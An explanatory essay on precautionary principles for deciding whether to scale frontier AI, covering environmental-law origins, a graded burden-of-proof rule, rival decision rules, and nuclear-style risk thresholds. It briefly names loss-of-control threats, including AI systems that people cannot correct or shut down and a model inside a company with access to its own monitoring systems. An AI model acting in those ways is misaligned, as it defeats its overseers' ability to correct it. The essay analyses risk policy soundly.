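# Precautionary principles for deciding whether to scale frontier AI

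## The decision to scale and the idea of precaution

A precautionary principle calls for protective action against a serious possible harm before science has established that harm. Governments began writing such principles into environmental law around 1970 and later extended them to food, chemicals and public health. *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe, 2020), an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of the idea, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies to which ethicists have applied it. In AI, the principle applies mainly to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and to their developers' recurring decision about whether to build or deploy a more capable one.

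### What scaling involves, and who decides

Scaling a model means making its successor more capable mainly by using more data, usually a larger network, and above all more compute, which is the arithmetic that specialised chips carry out during training. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. In the first phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make later predictions slightly better. Developers then give the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. After training, they can get more out of the same model by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies at once.

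Before training a model, developers have a good idea of what its average error in predicting text will be, because that error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows. The curve is a much poorer guide to which abilities will come with the lower error. To find out whether a new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, developers have to train it and test it, and even then they may miss an ability that a better test would have revealed.

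A capability step is a move from one level of AI capability to the next. A company can take one by training a new model or by putting a more capable one to use, and people must approve it at several points. The first commitment is financial, because the company orders chips and electricity long before it needs them. Managers then approve the training run, and they can halt it partway because engineers save intermediate versions of the model that can be tested. Once training ends, the company decides whether its own staff may use the model and for which tasks, such as answering questions, writing the company's software, or running the experiments that lead to the next model. Release usually comes last. The company can still restrict or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

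A model can do damage before it is released, though public argument tends to concentrate on release. Thieves can steal the weights, and a model working inside the company may have access to the systems its developers use to monitor it. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent either problem.

For now, executives at a small number of companies make most of these decisions. They act within policies that their companies wrote, and governments have begun to intervene, mainly around the release of models.

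Three kinds of catastrophe dominate the discussion. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use a model to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on vital infrastructure. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The third is AI-driven acceleration of AI research, in which models take over the work of improving models and capability rises faster than anyone can test it. This acceleration is dangerous largely because it leaves less time to notice and prevent the other two.

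### Where precaution comes from

None of these catastrophes has happened, so whoever decides on the next step has no past cases to consult. Environmental regulators faced a milder version of this problem half a century ago. Factories were releasing substances that might be doing lasting damage, and regulators tended to get proof only after the damage was done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Officials disregarded the danger before scientists had linked asbestos to lung disease, and by the time they had, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

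Sweden took a precautionary approach early, in its Environmental Protection Act of 1969. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, authorities did not have to demonstrate that an activity would cause harm. A risk was enough to justify protective measures or a ban, provided it was not too remote.

Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, traces the principle's name to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which emerged in the 1970s while West German officials were preparing legislation on air pollution. *Vorsorge* means roughly "foresight" or "making provision". Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, a contributor to *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), connects it with good household management, which sounds more constructive than the English word "precaution".

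German law sets this principle beside an older duty of danger prevention. *Precautionary principle* (2021), a page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, explains the difference. Danger prevention applies when people can foresee damage with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, when knowledge of the damage, its likelihood or its cause is still incomplete. Under precaution, the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk, which whoever is causing the risk must then refute. Legislators choose the response, which need not be a ban and can be as mild as a demand for information.

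The idea soon moved into international agreements, where small changes of wording mattered a good deal. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous pollutants "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they committed themselves to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". A government could still wait for fairly good evidence under the 1987 wording, but after 1990 it could hardly wait at all, at least when pollutants were poisonous, long-lasting and likely to build up in living things.

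### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not treat the lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out only one excuse for inaction, which is scientific uncertainty. A government violates it by doing nothing about a threat on the grounds that the science is unsettled, but not by doing nothing because the remedy costs too much or by giving no explanation. Turner and Hartzell (2004) argue in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions at all still conform perfectly to the Rio wording so long as they do not plead scientific uncertainty.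 The wording is also hard to follow. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, objects to its "triple negatives" and offers an affirmative definition instead. Ruling out the excuse was still useful, because governments had often used it.

Six years later, a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a much stronger statement. The organisers' account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), reports 32 participants. They complained that under existing methods, including risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove the harm afterwards. Their statement says that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens people's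 health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence, on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

That second sentence shifts the burden of proof to an activity's proponents. Turner and Hartzell observe that the first, which writers often quote by itself, does not. Nor does it settle who should take the measures or pay for them. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, which is when precaution is meant to apply. If nobody knows whether an activity is safe, it goes ahead when objectors carry the burden and is blocked when proponents do. The Wingspread group left open how much proof would be enough. Its organisers wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", a standard that hardly any activity could meet if taken literally.

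The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was meant to turn the principle into administrative practice, partly to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle only if they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the science as completely as they can, and still find the risk too uncertain to determine. They may then decide not to act. If they do act, the measures must be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of action and inaction, and stay open to revision as the science improves. The measures "must not aim at zero risk". A total ban will sometimes be excessive, but in other cases it may be the only possible response. The Commission considers the acceptable level of risk a political judgement that scientists cannot make on society's behalf.

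The European Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. European law already treated medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer had done the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products, consumers or public authorities might have to demonstrate the danger. Officials could shift that burden to the manufacturer case by case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule. Requiring AI developers to show that the risk is low before each capability step would treat frontier models the way European law treated medicines.

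### The three parts of every version

Despite their differences, these texts share a three-part structure. Turner and Hartzell take it from the philosopher Neil Manson, and Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a "tripod". The harm condition specifies what kind of damage is bad enough to count. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage. The prescribed response is what people must, or may, do when a case meets both conditions. The burden of proof is a separate matter, and some versions don't specify who bears it.

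| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea ministers, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Evidence of a causal link may fall short of absolute clarity | Control of pollutants, where necessary | No provision |
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat exists, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | No provision |
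| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat exists, with cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures | On the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects at odds with the level of protection society has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation, with the risk still uncertain | Proportionate, revisable measures, from research to a ban, or none | On the producer where law requires prior approval; otherwise case by case |

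Each part can go wrong separately. For example, a knowledge condition that requires only the bare possibility of harm covers almost anything, including many of the precautions themselves, while one that requires solid evidence fails in the uncertain cases for which people wanted a precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem and doubt that any formulation escapes it. The European Environment Agency handles it by asking for an "appropriate strength of scientific evidence", judged case by case. That is sensible, but people can still disagree about what strength is appropriate.

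The response is just as open, since "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, or arranging in advance to repair it. For a frontier model, these might be, respectively, deciding not to train it, protecting its weights against theft, limiting what it can access, and setting up an insurance fund. The fund would be of little use after a catastrophe that ended civilisation, so precaution against harms of that size depends almost entirely on measures that take effect before the harm occurs.

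### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish between risk and uncertainty, which people conflate in ordinary speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a choice involves risk when people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, and uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones.

A motor insurer deals in risk. It cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it has records of enough drivers to estimate quite closely how many will, and it sets its prices accordingly. Someone who finds a mushroom in the woods and cannot identify it faces uncertainty. The finder knows that eating it could lead to a good meal, illness or death, but does not know the probability of any of these, and making one up would not improve the decision. People are in a worse position still when they do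 not even know all the possible outcomes, which decision theorists call ignorance.

The distinction determines when precaution applies. Where people know both the harm and its probability, Bourguignon speaks of prevention, and the ordinary method of comparing the expected damage with the cost of avoiding it is enough. Precaution is for cases where the probabilities are unknown. The boundary is not sharp, since an insurer's tables are less reliable in a year of freak weather, and a forager who knows the local woods has some idea of the odds. Most people also use "risk" more loosely, for any chance of harm whether or not anyone can measure it, as in phrases such as "catastrophic risk".

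A developer about to train or use a more capable model is much more like the forager than like the insurer. Should the developer have to show strong grounds for believing that the risk of catastrophe is low before going ahead? And can anyone have such grounds about an event that has never happened?

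## A rule between a ban and free development

A graded precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A developer may take capability step *n* only if there are strong grounds to believe that the probability of harm *H* from that step is below a limit *r*. The rule is graded because more capable models require stronger evidence. A slightly better version of a weak model might pass after a few weeks of routine tests. A model that can do AI research by itself would need much better evidence, since it could do more damage and might be better at hiding its faults from testers.

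If nobody can tell whether the probability is above or below *r*, the developer has to wait. Good evidence removes that obstacle but doesn't oblige anyone to proceed, and a government could still stop the step for another reason, such as its effect on jobs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of rules that work this way, eliminating unacceptable options and leaving the choice among the rest to some other method. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed one in 2003 that eliminates every option with any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Taken literally, it might eliminate every option, because almost anything a large company does has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. The graded rule uses a threshold of *r* instead of Peterson's zero.

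### What has to be filled in

The rule forbids nothing until someone specifies its details, the most basic of which is the harm it covers. A rule that covers only human extinction would allow a model likely to help cause a pandemic that kills fifty million people, but one that covers any serious harm would apply to a lot of ordinary software. Someone also has to choose the limit *r*, which might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and that choice is moral and political as well as technical.

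The standard of evidence determines what "strong grounds" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers need only show safety up to some specified threshold. Critics of precaution sometimes assume that developers would have to prove safety with certainty, which would halt all progress, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. The threshold is separate from *r*. A regulator could set a lax limit of 1 in 100 and require overwhelming evidence that developers meet it, or set a strict limit and accept an educated guess.

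Someone also has to decide what counts as one step. Training a model, using it for the company's own research and releasing it could count as one step or three. A developer who can't get approval for one large step might split it into ten small ones, each with a risk just under a limit of 1 in 1,000, for a total risk of nearly 1 in 100.

Someone must also judge whether the rule's conditions are met. The developer's own staff know the model best but have the most to gain from a favourable judgment. Outside evaluators and regulators have less at stake but depend on the developer for access.

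The rule must also cover what happens when a developer fails to justify a step. The developer cannot take that step, but could gather more evidence, add safeguards or attempt something smaller, and then try again. If the model already exists and the developer has failed to justify using it, somebody has to guard the weights or delete them.

Most precautionary principles require evidence for restricting an activity rather than for continuing it. In the general form that the economist Alan Randall gives them, people must adopt a remedy of a certain strength once they have strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat. People may therefore carry on with an activity if there is little evidence about it, whereas under the graded rule they may not. This difference affects developers' incentives to investigate harm. As the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has pointed out, companies that can sell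 a product until someone proves it harmful have a reason not to look for harm, while companies that must show it is safe have a reason to pay for the research.

### Bans with and without conditions

An unconditional ban would stay in place whatever the evidence showed. Few people propose one for advanced AI, and the best-known call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, includes conditions for ending it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, defines superintelligence as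 AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Signatories disagree about what the Statement means. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". The AI researcher Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, it is close to the graded rule, and a scientific consensus on safety would certainly count as strong grounds. But the Statement sets no limit on the probability of harm, and it applies only to superintelligence, so it does not cover steps that stop short of that, however dangerous. It separately requires public buy-in, so a developer with perfect evidence of safety would still fail the test if most people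 did not want the technology.

To enforce such a prohibition, governments would have to intervene well before anyone reached superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. They think the halt might last for decades.

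Scher and colleagues could accept the graded rule in principle and still want the halt. They believe nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and if that's right, no developer can supply strong grounds for the steps that lead to one. The graded rule would then stop those steps as firmly as a ban would. Their disagreement with someone who expects developers to meet the rule's standard is mostly about evidence.

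### Weighing, worst cases and the freedom to innovate

The weak precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration rules out only one excuse for inaction, whereas cost-benefit analysis produces a decision. The analyst puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Under this method, any risk is acceptable if the expected gains are large enough.

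Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is.

The philosopher Max More devised the proactionary principle in opposition to precaution. More is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and he regards the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and even critical to humanity. Under his principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify doing so, count the opportunities people would lose, and keep the restriction proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

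### One decision under seven rules

A hypothetical case shows where these rules disagree. A developer wants to train a successor to its current model. *H* is a catastrophe that kills ten million people, and *r* is 1 in 1,000. The successor would bring benefits worth $200 billion, while keeping the old model would add no benefit or danger. The developer's best estimate of the probability of *H* is 1 in 2,000, but its tests are crude, and reviewers can't rule out a probability as high as 1 in 100.

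The developer could instead spend six months on better tests and safeguards, at a cost of $60 billion in delayed benefits. Suppose this work would lower the best estimate to 1 in 10,000 and leave the reviewers confident that the true figure is no higher than 1 in 1,500.

| Rule | Train now? | Train after six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional ban | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No if the successor would be superintelligent, otherwise no verdict | The same, unless both conditions are met |
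| Maximin | No | No |
| Graded precautionary rule | No | Allowed |
| Weak precautionary principle | No verdict | No verdict |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes | Yes, but training now is better |
| Proactionary principle | Yes | Yes |

If a cost-benefit analyst counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Training now carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, so the expected damage is $50 billion and the expected net benefit is $150 billion. Waiting yields $140 billion in benefits less $10 billion in expected damage, or $130 billion, so the analyst would recommend training now.

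Under the graded rule, the developer waits. Its best estimate is below the limit, but the reviewers can't exclude a probability ten times the limit, so the grounds for believing the estimate are not strong. By the best estimates, waiting costs $20 billion, but it gives society some protection if those estimates are wrong. If the probability of *H* were 1 in 100, the expected damage from training now would be $1 trillion, five times the benefit.

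The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests a partial way round such disagreements in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He proposes that regulators who know only a range of probabilities look for the break-even point. If the whole range lies on one side of it, they can decide without knowing anything more. Here the developer breaks even at a probability of 1 in 500, which lies well inside the range the reviewers consider possible, so this method does not settle the decision.

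Someone who follows maximin refuses both times, because the worst outcome of training is still ten million deaths. Lowering the probability to 1 in a billion would make no difference.

With other numbers, the rules that agree here would give different answers. Suppose a few critics argued, on thin evidence, for a best estimate of 1 in 400, and the analyst accepted it. The expected damage would rise to $250 billion and the analyst would refuse, whereas More would probably still ask the critics for a better case. The graded rule can also be more permissive than cost-benefit analysis, because it ignores benefits. If the reviewers had firmly established a probability of 1 in 2,000 but the successor was worth only $20 billion, the successor would pass the graded rule and fail the cost-benefit test.

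### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is a poor rule for most purposes. Between a gamble that pays either 7 or 6 and one that pays either 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the 15 is almost certain. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that maximin is nevertheless reasonable under four conditions, most of which come from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them:

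- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Sunstein retells Gardiner's illustration, in which option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds would be foolish to choose A for an extra $50.

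Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. A catastrophe that killed millions would plainly be unacceptable, and nobody has reliable probabilities for one. People dispute whether such a catastrophe is realistic, though many leading researchers think it is. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. I don't see how a permanent ban could escape this objection.

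This objection has less force against the graded rule, which delays the next model only until the developer has produced the evidence. People can still lose a lot from the delay, for instance if they are patients who will not live long enough to benefit from a later model.

Sunstein is known mainly as a critic of precaution because he argues that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including inaction. But in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) makes an exception for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators may do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

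Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply this principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues that international law obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction. Opponents of such regulation often cite Sunstein. Druzin and colleagues reply that in catastrophic cases Sunstein asks regulators to be cost-effective, by choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but not to show that the safety is worth its cost. This is fair to Sunstein's earlier work but less so to his 2024 article. There he wants regulators to roughly compare costs and benefits before they adopt maximin, because a society that spent everything on eliminating one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for extremely bad hazards that are 90 percent likely. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting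 to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible example.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to carry the burden of proof, since developers hold most of the information about their products. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible adverse effects, a stricter standard than strong grounds. They concede that this reversal does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

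Gardiner and Sunstein defend maximin for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, but a developer can satisfy the graded rule only by showing that a probability is below *r*. If nobody can say anything about the probability, no developer will ever pass, and the graded rule gives the same answers as maximin. The two rules can differ only under what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, where people can't give an exact probability but can give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. The developer then needs to show only that the upper bound is below *r*. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years.

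*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* offers a different basis for precaution.

As this 2023 paper argues, the principle is better justified by risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes, than by an aversion to unknown odds. On that view, precaution could be reasonable even when the probabilities are known.

Daniel Steel's requirement of proportionality helps to turn this support into a usable rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. In the invented case, recommending a six-month wait would be inconsistent if the delay itself had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to ten million deaths, perhaps because a more careless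 rival would get there first. If the developer could get the risk below the limit by restricting who uses the successor, efficiency would rule out a ban on training it.

### Peterson's proof and the replies to it

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. The argument rests on two theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful one and attacks it. The decision-maker in this theorem knows every possible outcome, has only rough likelihoods such as "not very likely", and sorts the outcomes into fatal and non-fatal. Peterson proves that four premises contradict one another:

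- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
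- Total order: the decision-maker can rank all the acts, and the rankings never run in a circle.

A gamble with equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10 illustrates the Archimedean condition. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten from −10 to −5 restores its value. The condition lets people accept less safety in return for large enough ordinary gains, which is roughly what the precautionary premise forbids. Peterson considers the other three premises reasonable and so rejects precaution as a rule for choosing between acts.

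One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that the theorem covers only cases in which people know all the possible outcomes, although precaution matters most when they don't. For example, nobody foresaw damage to the ozone layer when manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons. Another objection is that the Archimedean condition begs the question. Anyone drawn to precaution thinks that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, and the condition assumes the opposite.

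The third objection is that Peterson's precautionary premise compares acts only by their single most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. With invented numbers, repair Y kills the team in one scenario, which has a probability of 12 percent, and repair X kills it in four other scenarios, each with a probability of about 5 percent. X is more dangerous because its total risk is about 20 percent. But under Peterson's premise, X is preferable because its most likely fatal scenario is less probable than Y's, a conclusion no advocate of precaution would accept.

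Peterson replied to the objections, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, and doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes that people can't compare on one scale. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* then extended it to such outcomes, showing that contradictions remain even with a much weaker Archimedean condition and without the assumption that people can rank every pair of acts. Defenders of precaution therefore can't escape the problem just by saying that lives and money are incomparable.

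Peterson's argument applies less to the graded rule than to the principles he had in mind, because the graded rule doesn't rank acts by how likely they are to end in disaster. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it allows steps with risks of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000, and lets the developer choose the riskier one for its benefits. It therefore doesn't imply Peterson's precautionary premise. The reactor example doesn't affect it either, since *r* applies to the total probability of *H* by every route.

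The graded rule is awkward at its limit, where a trivial benefit is enough to justify a risk of 1 in 1,001 but no benefit can justify a risk of 1 in 999. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves further impossibility results showing how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The graded rule allows such trade-offs only below its limit. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and people tolerate them because a fixed limit is easier to enforce than a separate judgement about every driver.

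### A one-sided burden of proof

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik makes a more practical complaint about the popular idea that people should assume the worst about anything whose effects are uncertain. Suppose a company has two new pesticides and only one preliminary study of each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. If regulators assume the worst about both, they will spend as much effort controlling B as controlling A. Tomasik would rather give A a 0.9 probability of causing cancer and B a 0.4 probability, even if those figures are rough, than treat both as certain to cause it.

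The graded rule avoids most of this trouble. Both pesticides might fail at first, but B would need much less additional evidence to pass. The rule also doesn't require anyone to believe an untested product is dangerous before holding it back. Toxicologists, for example, usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. They use 100 as a provisional margin of safety, not as an estimate of how much more sensitive people are, and replace it when they learn more.

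Tomasik's other example is harder to answer. Paper mills that bleach with chlorine produce extremely toxic dioxin. Suppose a chemist invents an equally cheap bleach whose different by-products nobody has studied. They are very unlikely to be as bad as dioxin, so the mills should switch at once, but a regulator who demands proof that the new bleach is safe will keep them on chlorine. An AI developer could face the same choice between a flawed model already in use and a successor that is probably safer but hasn't been properly tested. A graded rule applied only to the successor would keep the flawed model in use. Steel's consistency requirement addresses this by making the developer judge continued use of the old model by the same limit. If both models fail, the developer may have to withdraw the old one as well or, where that isn't possible, use whichever carries the lower risk.

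Tomasik exempts technologies that are unlike anything before them from this complaint. The essay's example is molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. If it works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay would lose comparatively little, while the damage from a failure may last indefinitely. Expected value alone therefore favours going slowly. But Tomasik thinks careful developers who move too slowly may be overtaken by others before they have worked out how to protect anyone.

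## How low the risk must be, for one step and for many

To apply the graded rule, a developer needs a figure for *r*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a step may go ahead. Nuclear regulators have set such figures for decades, and people who propose limits for AI often compare them with those in older industries.

### What nuclear regulators tolerate

Most nuclear limits apply to the chance that one particular person dies in a given year. Under the British limits for members of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

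Workers may face a higher risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which then oversaw nuclear safety in Britain, set their limit at about 1 in 1,000 a year in a 1992 document that ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still makes available. It based the figure on the risks British workers in dangerous jobs already accepted, which ordinarily exceeded that level only for fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots. An earlier public inquiry had suggested limiting the average worker's risk to 1 in 5,000. The Executive declined to make that a standard because an operator could lower the average by counting staff who never go near the radiation. An AI developer could similarly lower its average risk per model by releasing many harmless ones.

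When the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, a British operator may run the plant but must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a £1 million filter would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over the life of the plant, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then worth £200,000, so the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator may well have to buy it anyway, because a cost of five times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate.

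The British are still arguing about this test. In 2011 a judge in the country's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026 the government promised an independent panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the panel was due to report by June, and the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

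A middle zone would be vague, but it would improve the graded rule, under which a developer whose risk is just below the limit has no reason to reduce it further. An ALARP duty below the limit would require that developer to keep adding safeguards as long as they were reasonably cheap.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. That existing risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal is roughly 1 in 2,000,000 a year. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives a rounder figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for the commission. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. The commission uses these goals mainly to judge whether it needs new safety requirements.

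### From one person's risk to everyone's

A limit on each person's risk is a poor guide to how low the risk of extinction must be. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the reactor will kill about one of them per century on average. If an AI system has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 of killing everyone, each person faces the same risk as the reactor's neighbours, but the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year.

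Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and they disagree about these far more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probabilities that authorities accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. British officials accepted 1 in 1 million for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss officials accepted 1 in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations, which is 100,000 times stricter.

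Neither figure transfers easily to AI. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would be 8 million times as deadly as one that killed 1,000. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, even the British limit would have to fall to about 1 in 8 trillion a year. No developer could produce evidence that a risk was that low, so a regulator who adopted this limit would in effect ban the technology.

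The same arithmetic shows that *r* has to depend on the size of the harm. A limit of 1 in 1,000 allows 10,000 expected deaths for a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, and 8 million for extinction.

### The Faust parameter

The best-known risk limit for AI comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI that year. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

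Some readers took this for an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was only a tolerance, but also estimated a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Aaronson thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and so favoured going on "with extreme caution". This estimate puts the danger right at the limit. A developer bound by the graded rule couldn't proceed on that basis, because a rough guess of 2 percent is not strong grounds for believing that the risk is below 2 percent.

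In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks whether even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be acceptable for the release of a single model. That would still amount to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

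Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, as Blaise Pascal did in arguing that even a slight chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God. Decision theorists have never agreed on whether such multiplication is sound, because trusting it completely leads to absurd advice. Crossing a street has a tiny chance, which Häggström puts above 1 in 10³⁰, of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. With the largest published estimates of how many people might ever live, even a probability that small yields trillions of expected deaths, so the calculation would rule out ever leaving the house.

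With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more modest estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, the 8,000 deaths become 10 billion. Häggström now considers such figures an impractical detour, because the people alive today are reason enough for concern.

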